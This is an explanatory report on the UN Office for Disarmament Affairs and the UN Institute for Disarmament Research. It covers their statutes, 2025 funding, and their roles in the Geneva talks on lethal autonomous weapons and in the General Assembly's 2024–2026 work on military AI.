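# UNODA and UNIDIR on autonomous weapons and military AI

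## The two bodies and the rules and money that connect them

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) both work on arms control. UNODA is a department of the Secretariat, the UN's permanent civil service, and answers to the Secretary-General. It runs the meetings where states discuss weapons and drafts the Secretary-General's reports on disarmament. UNIDIR is based in Geneva and has its own statute, director and trustees. It publishes studies under its own name, largely for the diplomats who attend those meetings. Both now spend part of their time on artificial intelligence in weapons and in armed forces generally.

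An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and states have not agreed on a legal definition. Military AI is any use of AI by armed forces, including in weapons, logistics, intelligence analysis and software that advises commanders. The two categories overlap only in part, because an autonomous weapon can select targets using simple rules rather than AI, and much military AI does not fire weapons. An expert group of state delegations discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, while the General Assembly discusses military AI separately.

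### What each body does

The UN Secretary-General's bulletin *Organization of the Office for Disarmament Affairs* (2008) sets out the Office's duties. The High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, an under-secretary-general, heads the Office. Its staff support the First Committee (the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security), the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the review conferences of disarmament treaties, and any expert groups the Assembly sets up. In Geneva they also advise the chairs of the Conference and its subsidiary bodies on procedure. The Office's duties also include identifying emerging issues, analysing what they mean for the UN and recommending strategies to the Secretary-General.

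UNIDIR describes itself as an autonomous institution within the UN that conducts independent research, and its stated mission includes advising states and hosting dialogues between them. In the Institute's annual report for 2025, which the United Nations (2026) issued in July, the Director counted 132 publications, 175 events and the equivalent of 77 full-time posts. The Security and Technology Programme, which covers AI and cybersecurity, was the largest research team, with 20.5 of those posts.

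The Office does some analysis and the Institute does a good deal of convening, so they differ more clearly in whom their work is for. UNODA staff write their analyses for the Secretary-General, who has to deal with all the member states at once, whereas UNIDIR publishes its studies directly for anyone to read.

### From a French proposal to a statute

The idea of an institute came from French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who proposed it on 25 May 1978 at the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, according to a chronology by UNIDIR (1996). The Assembly asked for options that December and a year later chose a small institute inside the UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR), to last until the next special session on disarmament. It opened in Geneva on 1 October 1980. At that session, in June 1982, Norway proposed making the institute autonomous.

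In December 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 37/99 K, *Institutional arrangements relating to the process of disarmament* (1982), without a vote. A Secretariat paper by the United Nations (1984) summarised its terms for UNIDIR as autonomy, voluntary funding and a "close relationship" with the Department for Disarmament Affairs. That department did not yet exist when the resolution passed, and in the same text the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to create it from the Secretariat's smaller Centre for Disarmament. The United Nations' *Department for Disarmament Affairs* (1983) gives its starting date as 1 January 1983. On the same day UNIDIR's accounts, $92,400 in deficit, were separated from UNITAR's. After several reorganisations, the Department became UNODA in 2007. The Assembly designed the two bodies together, so the later question of whether the UN needs both is partly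 about that design.

The statute took two years longer because of trouble over funding. The trustees' first draft, in 1983, combined voluntary funding with a possible grant from the UN's regular budget. The Assembly's budget advisers found the wording vague and warned of later difficulties, so the Assembly sent the draft back. In 1984 the trustees submitted a revised text and requested $146,500, half of the $293,000 they expected from donors.

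According to the United Nations paper on that request, Secretariat officials looked for savings in the Department for Disarmament Affairs that might pay for the grant. They identified three low-priority activities, one of which produced "research papers providing in-depth political analyses of trends and events", but decided to keep all three. The Department was therefore writing its own research papers while states were approving a research institute alongside it.

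The UN General Assembly approved UNIDIR's statute on 17 December 1984, in resolution 39/148 H. The Assembly's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984) records 141 votes in favour, 1 against and 3 abstentions. The statute took effect two weeks later.

### The terms of the statute

The text, which the UN General Assembly annexed to the resolution, has twelve short articles. Article I describes the Institute as "an autonomous institution within the framework of the United Nations" that is meant to do independent research and work closely with the Department. Each side in later arguments about the relationship between the two bodies can cite this wording.

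Article II sets four aims for the research:

- to give states fuller data on security, the arms race and disarmament;
- to promote informed participation by all states;
- to assist ongoing negotiations through "objective and factual studies and analyses";
- to do longer-term work that might prompt new negotiations.

Only the third ties the Institute to talks already under way. The fourth allows researchers to work on subjects that no government has yet agreed to negotiate. Officials who service the negotiations would be uncomfortable doing such work.

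A Board of Trustees governs the Institute under Article III. It sets principles for the Institute's work, adopts the annual programme and budget, and may recommend a subvention, which is a grant from the UN regular budget. Under Article IV the Secretary-General appoints the Director after consulting the Board. The Director drafts the programme, hires the staff and directs them. The Director and staff may not take instructions from any government or from "any authority external to the United Nations". The Secretariat is part of the United Nations, so for independence from it they rely on the word "autonomous" in Article I and on the trustees' control of the programme.

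The financial rules are in Articles VII and VIII. Voluntary contributions are the Institute's main source of income. The subvention may not exceed half of the voluntary income that the Institute has received or been promised in writing for the year. If the Assembly asks for extra work, the regular budget pays for it. The Director may accept unconditional gifts and gifts for activities the trustees have approved. Any other gift needs the consent of the trustees, who must take the Secretary-General's comments into account. The Director prepares the budget in consultation with the Department and the UN's finance office.

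### Who governs whom

UNIDIR's Board of Trustees is also the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which, according to UNODA, advises the Secretary-General on arms limitation. The Secretary-General chooses all fifteen members. They meet twice a year, alternating between New York and Geneva, and UNIDIR's Director sits with them ex officio. A UNODA official serves as the Board's secretary, and under the 2008 bulletin the Office gives the Board both "substantive" and clerical support.

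UNIDIR's independence owes more to who sits on the panel that supervises its Director than to anything in its statute. The formal arrangement is a strange way to secure autonomy, because the Secretary-General chooses both the Director and the panel, and a department under the Secretary-General's authority staffs the panel's meetings. But UNODA would find it hard to steer the current panel quietly. According to UNIDIR's list, it consists mostly of retired ambassadors, academics and heads of research institutes, including the director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, with one person from each of the Security Council's five permanent members.

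Formally, UNODA has few powers over UNIDIR. The Office has a right to be consulted while the Director prepares the budget, and it can fund projects. It cannot adopt or reject the research programme, and the statute gives it no veto over publications. Any other influence it has comes through the Secretary-General, whom the High Representative advises on all disarmament matters. UNIDIR has even less influence over UNODA. Its Director sits on a panel that advises the Secretary-General, and its researchers can present studies to diplomats, but they have no authority over how the Office runs meetings or drafts reports. Neither body can change the terms between them, because Article XII leaves amendments to the General Assembly. This is one reason the 2025 proposal to consolidate the Institute into the Office was not purely administrative.

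The two bodies work together easily enough day to day. Their standing joint activity is the Disarmament Orientation Course, a yearly introduction for diplomats who have just arrived in Geneva or are about to. According to UNIDIR's *Building diplomatic capacity in disarmament and global security*, the course is meant especially for small missions, whose delegates cover several other subjects besides disarmament, and 47 diplomats and officials attended between 15 and 25 September 2025. UNIDIR's Director and the head of UNODA's Geneva branch opened it together.

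UNIDIR's *Programme 2025 Disarmament Orientation Course* (2025) lists six modules. The last covered autonomous weapons, other military AI and cybersecurity in two hours, including a simulated negotiation on autonomous weapons. This may be the first systematic account of the subject that a delegate from a small mission receives, and it comes from both UNODA and UNIDIR.

### The 2025 accounts

UNIDIR's revenue in 2025 was $12.7 million, down from $14.3 million the year before. Voluntary contributions made up 87 per cent of it. The table, based on the accounts in the United Nations report, lists the five largest donors and some smaller sources that bear on the Institute's independence. The percentages are shares of total revenue.

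| Source | 2025 amount (US$) | Share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| European Union | 2,026,287 | 15.9% |
| Germany | 1,966,585 | 15.5% |
| Switzerland | 952,639 | 7.5% |
| Norway | 930,462 | 7.3% |
| Italy | 920,408 | 7.2% |
| UN regular budget (subvention) | 786,442 | 6.2% |
| Canada | 751,949 | 5.9% |
| Microsoft | 250,000 | 2.0% |
| UNODA | 191,020 | 1.5% |
| Everything else, net of refunds | about 3,942,000 | 31.0% |

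The subvention is far below its legal ceiling of half the Institute's voluntary income. The trustees asked for the full half in 1984, but the 2025 grant came to about 7 per cent of voluntary income. About 91 per cent of the grant paid for two staff, the Director and the Executive Officer. The rest paid for briefings to the UN's regional groups and three events outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The subvention faced a possible 20 per cent cut for 2026. The Institute also reimburses the UN for administrative support under Article IX. In 2025 it paid the UN Office at Geneva $608,785 for rent and services, more than three-quarters of the subvention it received.

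Donors attached conditions to most of the money they gave in 2025. They tightly earmarked 44 per cent, tying it to particular projects, and softly earmarked another 49 per cent for a research programme as a whole. The Director could spend the remaining 7 per cent, or $909,856, freely. Conditions were tighter in 2024, when donors tightly earmarked 59 per cent and left 5 per cent free.

These figures can be read as evidence of UNIDIR's independence. If UNODA's transfer and the subvention had both disappeared in 2025, UNIDIR would have lost less than 8 per cent of its revenue, though it would have had to find another source for the Director's salary. UNODA supplied only 1.5 per cent of UNIDIR's income, which gives it little power to discipline the institute through the budget. No single donor supplied as much as a sixth. The 44 donors included all five permanent members of the Security Council,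 which the Director emphasizes.

It should be discounted somewhat, because the five together gave about $859,000, less than 7 per cent of revenue, including $20,000 from China. The United States gave $149,589 and received a refund of $299,830, so it received more than it gave.

The other reading is that UNIDIR now depends on several funders instead of one. The European Union and Germany together supplied 31 per cent of revenue, and the five largest donors, all European, supplied 53 per cent. Because 93 per cent of contributions are tied to a specific project or programme, donors have a large say in which subjects get studied. In resolution 79/73, *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), the UN General Assembly repeated its concern about the Institute's near-total reliance on voluntary funding and urged donors to loosen their conditions for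 the sake of its "viability, independence, impartiality" and the quality of its work.

The second worry seems more serious, though it has limits. Article VII gives the trustees some control, since a gift for a particular activity requires either that they have approved the activity or that they give specific consent. Influence over what the Institute studies also does not give a donor control over what it finds. The accounts contain no sign that a donor has bought a conclusion, but they would be unlikely to show it. Readers may want to know more about Microsoft's gift, because the company sells AI and the Institute launched a proposed framework for responsible industry behaviour in military AI as part of its work towards a February 2026 summit on the subject. The table of contributions gives the size of each gift but not its purpose, so it does not show whether the gift and the framework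 are connected.

Governments have a more open interest in the research. Germany, Switzerland and Norway help pay for research on weapons that their own diplomats are discussing, and those diplomats read it during talks with delegations whose governments gave a few thousand dollars or nothing.

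## How UNIDIR research reaches the expert group on autonomous weapons

UNIDIR's statute lists assisting negotiations as one of its aims, and the talks on autonomous weapons are a good place to check whether it has done so. UNIDIR has studied the subject since 2013, and states have discussed it in Geneva for more than ten years. UNIDIR clearly took questions from the delegates, but examples of delegates adopting its wording are much harder to find.

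### How the expert group works

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty to which its parties add protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party may take part.

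In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Elements are draft provisions. An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so delegations could draft the contents of a treaty without agreeing to have one. A decision by consensus passes only if no state objects, so each of the convention's 128 parties has a veto.

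Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group and maintained its draft, known as the rolling text. He presented a version, delegations commented, and his team revised it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from 26 November 2024 and revisions in March, May and September 2025. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could accept a paragraph for months and still reject it on the last day.

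UNODA acts as the group's secretariat and publishes its documents. The convention's Implementation Support Unit, which is part of UNODA's Geneva branch, sent delegations practical notes in January and June 2026, according to UNODA. The parties to the convention decide how long the group meets. They set its ten days for 2026 at a 31-minute meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. UNODA can help a chair with procedure and paperwork, but the chair is responsible for the draft.

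### Routes from UNIDIR to the delegates

Published reports are the easiest route to document. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) wrote *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* to support the group's work "in 2021 and beyond". The report summarises what delegations had said and what UNIDIR had found on six topics from the group's discussions.

UNIDIR also reaches delegates through teaching and events. Besides the orientation course, it held a conference on AI, security and ethics in March 2025 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, according to its *Artificial intelligence and autonomy*. Research institutes and campaign groups also hold side events, which are talks held between formal meetings.

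Advice to the chair or to a delegation could have the most direct effect, but it is the hardest to trace. Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that In den Bosch held an online consultation on 28 January 2026 for observers, which include international organisations and civil society groups, and took them through his team's latest changes. Someone who persuades the chair at such a meeting, or persuades a diplomat in a private briefing, can change the draft without being cited in it.

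Microsoft and four governments, including the Netherlands, were funding UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme when the 2021 report came out. Dutch diplomats began drafting the rolling text three years later. They had good reason to know the research, so it could plausibly have influenced their draft, but the funding does not establish that they used it.

### The research up to 2021

UNIDIR started work on autonomy three years before states created the expert group, and by 2021 it had produced 15 studies. Spazian and colleagues cite most of them, so readers can follow the order in which the ideas appeared.

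An early UNIDIR study, from 2014, listed the technical features that increase or reduce a weapon's autonomy, including its sensors, its communications and the limits its operators set on where it may go. A 2015 UNIDIR paper on ethics distinguished whether a state may lawfully use a weapon from whether it should. It also said there might sometimes be a moral obligation to use an autonomous weapon, if doing so reduced overall harm.

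A 2016 study examined accidents. Parts of a complex system can interact in ways its designers did not foresee, and so can two autonomous systems that encounter each other. Adding a backup may not help, because it makes the system more complicated and can lead operators to trust the machine too much.

In 2017 UNIDIR described three ways to define an autonomous weapon: by its technology, by the role left to a human, or by the tasks it performs alone. UNODA's Occasional Paper No. 30, *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, appeared that November, the month the expert group first met. Delegates were getting background reading from both UNODA, which serviced the talks, and UNIDIR, which studied them.

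The definition in the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 resembles some of UNIDIR's work. It covers weapons and other components that work together as one system and can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. UNIDIR had urged states to treat such weapons as "systems of systems" rather than define the AI component alone, and the definition's list of functions matches the task-based approach. But the drafters could have found the idea of defining these weapons by function in several places. A 2012 US Defense Department directive, issued a year before UNIDIR began work on the subject, already defined autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets.

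Studies in 2020 and 2021 examined human control in more detail. One described human involvement in the use of force as spread along a chain of people, from political leaders and developers to commanders and operators, many of whom make their decisions long before an attack. Another dealt with predictability and understandability, meaning how far users can foresee what a system will do and understand why it did it. UNIDIR argued that both depend on the user's training and the surroundings, not only on the machine, so a system that is predictable over open sea may not be predictable over a town.

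A 2021 study of data concluded that poor testing can reduce an armed force's responsibility for the harm an autonomous system causes when it fails. Every autonomous system fails sometimes, so commanders know that failures will come, but they may be unable to know which ones. If testing gave a force no reason to expect a particular fault, the force could not reasonably be held responsible for ignoring it.

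UNIDIR also ran table-top exercises on the human part in using autonomous weapons and published a summary of them in 2021. In a table-top exercise participants talk through an invented operation and say what they would decide, so the results are expert judgements rather than measurements of equipment. According to Spazian and colleagues, the exercises indicated that the right level of human control depends on:

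- the system's technical characteristics;
- the doctrine and rules of engagement written for it;
- the environment, the target and the adversary;
- the military gain or loss from using autonomy in that setting;
- the law that applies.

UNIDIR concluded that some autonomy in specific tasks and conditions could be feasible and lawful, as long as states applied the law throughout the weapon's life. It judged that systems performing every step of a mission alone were probably not feasible, militarily desirable or legal. Of these judgments, the one about feasibility has become outdated fastest. By November 2026, Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) was describing growing alarm at the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

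### Legal weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that many states have joined, requires each of them to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The article does not prescribe a method, require the state to publish its findings or give any outside body a right to inspect them.

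This is manageable for artillery shells. Engineers fire many of them and measure their accuracy and blast, and lawyers compare the results with the rules. The shells that soldiers later use behave like the ones tested.

Software that selects targets breaks that link in two ways. If it keeps learning after it enters service, the army is soon using a system that nobody has reviewed. Freezing the software prevents this, but it can still meet conditions missing from its training data, such as snow, smoke or vehicles painted to deceive it. No test programme can cover every combination, and a high test score may be a poor guide to performance in a place that differs from the test range.

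Spazian and colleagues drew demanding requirements for reviewers from UNIDIR's studies. Reviewers would have to measure the system's reliability in the settings where the state intends to use it and model its possible failures and their effects. They would also have to check that training and test conditions closely matched real ones, that the system showed no harmful bias, and that its human operators could anticipate or respond to faults. UNIDIR added that current testing methods need a significant overhaul before any of this is possible, and that reviewers may have to revise their findings regularly if the system changes over time.

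Delegations had discussed many of the same points. The table compares the expert group's documents with UNIDIR's findings, using Spazian and colleagues' citations for both.

| Issue | Expert group | UNIDIR |
|---|---|---|
| Value of reviews | "Essential" to lawful use (chair's summary, 2020) | A list of what a review must establish (2020–21) |
| Testing | A particular difficulty with autonomous weapons (2018) | Existing methods do not suit complex autonomous systems (2016, 2021) |
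| Systems that learn | Would each change require a new review? (2018) | Findings may need regular revision (2021) |
| Whole-life checks | Regular evaluation, as one option (chair's summary, 2020) | Strict application of the law throughout the life cycle (2021) |
| Sharing practice | Exchange of information and best practice, as an option (2017, 2019) | No finding in the 2021 report |

The dates suggest that the group did not simply take these ideas from UNIDIR. The group's 2018 report already recorded the question of whether a self-learning system needs a new review "every time it changed itself". UNIDIR's finding on re-review appeared three years later, in the summary of its exercises, so the researchers were answering a question that delegates had already asked. Delegates had also discussed whole-life evaluation and the sharing of practice before 2021. A UNIDIR study came first only on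 testing, and that problem was familiar enough to engineers that delegates could have learned of it elsewhere.

The group's most formal statement on reviews of new weapons is one of the eleven guiding principles it adopted in 2019, and it closely follows the wording of an even older source, Article 36. Diplomats who must reach consensus have good reason to reuse treaty language that many of their governments have already accepted, so a new recommendation from a research institute starts at a disadvantage.

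This evidence shows only resemblance. Stronger evidence would be a working paper in which a delegation credited UNIDIR for a proposal, or a distinctive phrase that appeared in a UNIDIR study and later in the draft. The 2021 report cannot provide such evidence, because UNIDIR's own staff did the matching. They wrote that UNIDIR's projects had largely focused on matters the group had identified as relevant, which would produce a close match even if no delegate had read the research.

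UNIDIR's work is more useful than the group's wording to an official who has to carry out a review, because UNIDIR explained what reviewers would need to find out. The group only called reviews essential and noted that they are difficult. UNIDIR's work could therefore change what a defence ministry does even if it doesn't change what states agree in Geneva.

### The 2026 scenario compendium

UNIDIR's main recent contribution, a compendium of scenarios by Giacomo Persi Paoli, Ioana Puscas and Yasmin Afina, applies the same approach to the battlefield. UNIDIR published it on 15 June 2026 and reported the launch on 3 July in Lopez Conte (2026), *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*. The scenarios cover air, land and naval operations, in wars between states and in civil wars. Each comes with questions about international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct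 in war.

UNIDIR suggests that governments use the scenarios at home to test their policies and rules of engagement. In international talks, delegations could answer the same questions and see where they interpret the law differently. UNIDIR expects the material to be especially useful to states that cannot model such operations themselves.

An invented case, not one of UNIDIR's, shows what this kind of exercise can bring out. An air force wants to send an armed drone over a road for two hours to find and destroy a single mobile missile launcher. The enemy is jamming communications, so nobody can call the drone back. In tests, the software recognised launchers 90 per cent of the time and mistook civilian trucks for launchers 0.5 per cent of the time. About 400 trucks use the road in two hours.

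The law first requires the attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians. Despite its good test scores, the drone would on average flag 0.9 launchers and two of the 400 trucks (0.5 per cent), so only about 31 per cent of the vehicles it flags would be launchers. If snow tripled the error rate, the drone would flag six trucks.

The attacker must also compare the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. The commander has to do this before take-off, without knowing whether the launcher will be in an empty field or beside a clinic when the drone finds it.

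The commander also has a duty to take feasible precautions. One might be to wait until night, when 20 trucks use the road. The expected number of false alarms would fall to 0.1, and about 90 per cent of flagged vehicles would be launchers. This would make the legal case for using the same software much stronger. Two delegations could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether 90 per cent is enough, and it would help them to know that this is where they differ.

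The case also shows why a legal weapons review is not enough on its own. A reviewer who approved the drone two years earlier would have known its error rate but not the traffic on this road. The approval would therefore need to limit where, when and for how long an armed force may use the drone.

The compendium came out on 15 June, eleven weeks before the expert group's final session, which was early enough for delegations to use it. The date is weak evidence that UNIDIR timed it for that session, because separate UN consultations on military AI began in Geneva the same day.

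### The September session and the Review Conference

The group's last session under its mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members, but the group decides by consensus, so a majority cannot adopt anything.

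In a working paper on the draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, urged states not to weaken the definition in paragraph 25 and drew attention to the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 (ICRC, 2026). Anyone can compare those requests with the adopted report. UNIDIR presents its compendium as neutral and asks for no particular wording. This probably makes the compendium easier for rival delegations to use, but its influence on the report can't be traced in the same way.

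The parties reached agreement overnight, after the session's scheduled end. The text is non-binding, but The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in over a decade. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

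The CCW Review Conference in November was to decide the next step. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to draft a new protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW to begin negotiations (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

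Three weeks later that majority conceded most of what it wanted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a newsletter that favours a treaty, gives the fullest account of the last night. On Friday delegates were still discussing a protocol. By about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

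On 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to develop an instrument within two years but did not decide whether it would be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

UNIDIR's known contribution to the year's talks was the compendium. Neither Reuters nor Løvold mentions the Institute in reporting the result, but this is weak evidence about its influence because news stories seldom credit background research. The argument that night was about whether to negotiate at all, which studies of predictability or targeting scenarios could hardly settle. This research may matter more in 2027 and 2028, when delegates have to decide what the instrument should contain.

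## Military AI in the General Assembly and at parallel conferences

Armed forces use AI for much besides autonomous weapons. A decision-support system might search drone video and intercepted calls for possible targets, each of which an officer then approves or rejects. Such systems are outside the expert group's subject because a person decides. But if the software proposes 100 targets an hour, the officer has 36 seconds to review each one.

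The General Assembly took up wider military uses of AI in 2024. Since then, UNODA has handled the official proceedings, while UNIDIR has published advice and run conferences for many of the same people.

### From the first resolution to the consultations

The Netherlands and South Korea drafted resolution 79/239, which the Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024, according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, a web page from the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC). The Secretary-General then invited states, international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, companies and scientists to submit views on military AI. He asked them to focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", which kept the consultation away from the expert group's subject.

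UNIDIR wrote a briefing note to help governments prepare their submissions. In March 2025 it also held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which drew more than 500 people in Geneva and 6,000 online and helped participants with their submissions. For a small foreign ministry with nobody who works on AI, this support may have decided whether it replied at all. Finding out whether the support changed what governments wrote would require comparing the submissions with the note and with what speakers said at the conference.

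The Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (United Nations, 2025), came out on 5 June 2025. It summarises the submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions", so no government had to endorse another's view. UNODA drafted the report and could decide how to group and condense these views, but it had little room to judge between them.

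UNIDIR's researchers had more freedom. In July 2025 Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, which offered policymakers a "road map" for what to do next. UNODA keeps a copy in its online library with the papers on resolution 79/239, so the diplomats drafting the next resolution could easily find it. The Dutch and South Korean drafters probably knew it already, since UNIDIR lists their countries among the funders of the programme that produced it.

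Those two governments tabled a second resolution that autumn. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors had taken careful note of the Secretary-General's report and consulted other governments bilaterally, in small groups and in open meetings. The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 5 December 2025. It called for a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026, open to all states and to international organisations, academics, civil society and industry. Under the two operative paragraphs that UNODA (2026) quoted in its invitation, the Office is to support the meeting and write a "factual summary" of it for the First Committee.

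UNIDIR's researchers favour including companies in these discussions and examining an AI system over its whole life cycle, from design to retirement. Resolution 80/58 contains both ideas, but the Secretary-General had invited companies to comment before the road map appeared, and the Assembly had already listed the stages of the life cycle in resolution 79/239. The paragraph that sets the meeting's subject refers delegates to the Secretary-General's report and does not mention the road map. Even if the match were closer, it would be hard to tell who influenced whom, because governments that fund research and also draft resolutions can easily pass their own ideas to the researchers.

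*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia opposed the resolution in committee on 6 November. The full Assembly then adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. At the same meeting, the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Resolution 80/58 won the larger majority partly because it called only for attendance at a meeting.

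### The informal exchanges of June 2026

UNODA's agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), divided the three days into 13 sessions, most with a list of guiding questions. The first day began with vocabulary, including what the "military domain" covers and how AI safety differs from AI security. Three sessions then covered eleven stages in the life of an AI system, from pre-design to decommissioning. For deployment and use, UNODA asked what forms of supervision and override people need when AI contributes to military decisions. For sale and procurement, it asked what safeguards would prevent illegal transfers, and for operation, it asked how far legal weapons reviews are relevant to military AI.

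Other sessions were on AI's links with cyber operations, biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons, and on help for states with less expertise. The last afternoon was for discussing next steps, and UNODA's questions for it included "How can duplication of efforts across different initiatives be avoided?"

This was UNODA's main chance to influence the cycle. Its officials could decide that every delegation should spend an hour on data quality or procurement, but they could not propose an answer. Afterwards, the resolution limited them to a factual account of what others had said.

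The meeting was the first of its kind under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Speakers discussed American practice, including the Maven Smart System, software that US forces used to help find targets in Iran between February and April 2026. The United States, the government best placed to explain how officers check Maven's suggestions, did not attend.

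Many participants worried that AI shortens the time for human judgment, so its errors could kill civilians or escalate a conflict. Many speakers insisted that only humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. According to NDTV, India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the meeting that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines" and also asked for fair access to AI for developing countries. These positions are compatible, but the second makes a state wary of any control that would limit the technology to a few countries.

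Delegations disagreed about remedies, which ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Klare reported that there was no consensus and that Russia adamantly opposed anything binding.

States agreed more on continuing to talk. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reported that most states wanted a new UN process and many favoured an open-ended working group, a body that any member state can join. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and included all the major powers, and suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, a forum in New York that makes recommendations and where any state can block a result. Earlier in the year, however, the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there, and the Commission had been reduced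 to informal talks about its working methods. The United States was therefore likely to oppose Russia's suggestion.

Just Security suggested that a consensus rule might persuade Russia and the United States to take part, since each would have a veto. That is probably right about attendance, but the expert group has had such a rule for a decade, and in November the majority there had to give up the word "negotiate" because of it.

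### What the First Committee decided

Timing was also a problem for the sponsors, because the First Committee would vote in October but the parties to the CCW would not settle the future of the autonomous weapons talks until late November. If the Assembly set up a working group before then, the group might duplicate whatever the CCW decided, but if the Assembly waited, it could lose a year.

On 30 October 2026 the committee adopted the third Dutch and South Korean resolution with 171 states in support. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* for the South Korean government's website. This keeps the subject in the UN, but the wording is more cautious than the "open-ended working group" many delegations had discussed in June. Three weeks later the CCW extended its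 own talks on autonomous weapons by two years, so delegates will discuss those weapons and the rest of military AI in parallel.

By this point UNODA had supported every official stage of the cycle. UNIDIR had no formal role in any stage, but it prepared participants beforehand and gave them somewhere to continue their discussions afterwards.

### Two programmes of dialogue

The clearest example of a parallel conference was UNIDIR's second Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which opened in Geneva on 18 June, the morning after the exchanges closed, so visiting diplomats could attend both. Speakers on both programmes included Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of UNODA, and Song Si-jin, South Korea's disarmament ambassador.

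UNODA asked delegations at the exchanges to keep their opening statements to three minutes. At its conference, UNIDIR gave half an hour to an employee of Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armed forces, to demonstrate "building blocks" for AI governance. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) also lists speakers from Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, the German defence company Helsing and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg. Russian and Chinese diplomats spoke. No US official appears on the programme, but it does include researchers from Johns Hopkins, Berkeley and MIT, whereas American experts had been missing from the previous meeting.

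The two bodies' smaller activities are harder to tell apart. UNODA runs the Military AI, Peace & Security (MAPS) Dialogues, a series that consisted of two webinars and a workshop in 2025. It also runs a companion podcast, PodMAPS. UNIDIR has a Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics; an online AI Policy Portal; regional consultations; and, since 17 June 2026, a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The table compares these activities, using descriptions from UNODA's *Military AI, Peace & Security*, UNIDIR (2026) and UNIDIR's page for the Centre (2026).

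| Activity | Audience | Purpose | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODA: MAPS Dialogues and podcast | States, experts and the public | Inclusive multilateral dialogue on military AI | None named on the home page |
| UNIDIR: Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics | Experts, including a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing | Collaboration across countries and professions | UNIDIR's donors |
| UNIDIR: AI Policy Portal | Anyone online | Reference on AI policy | UNIDIR's donors |
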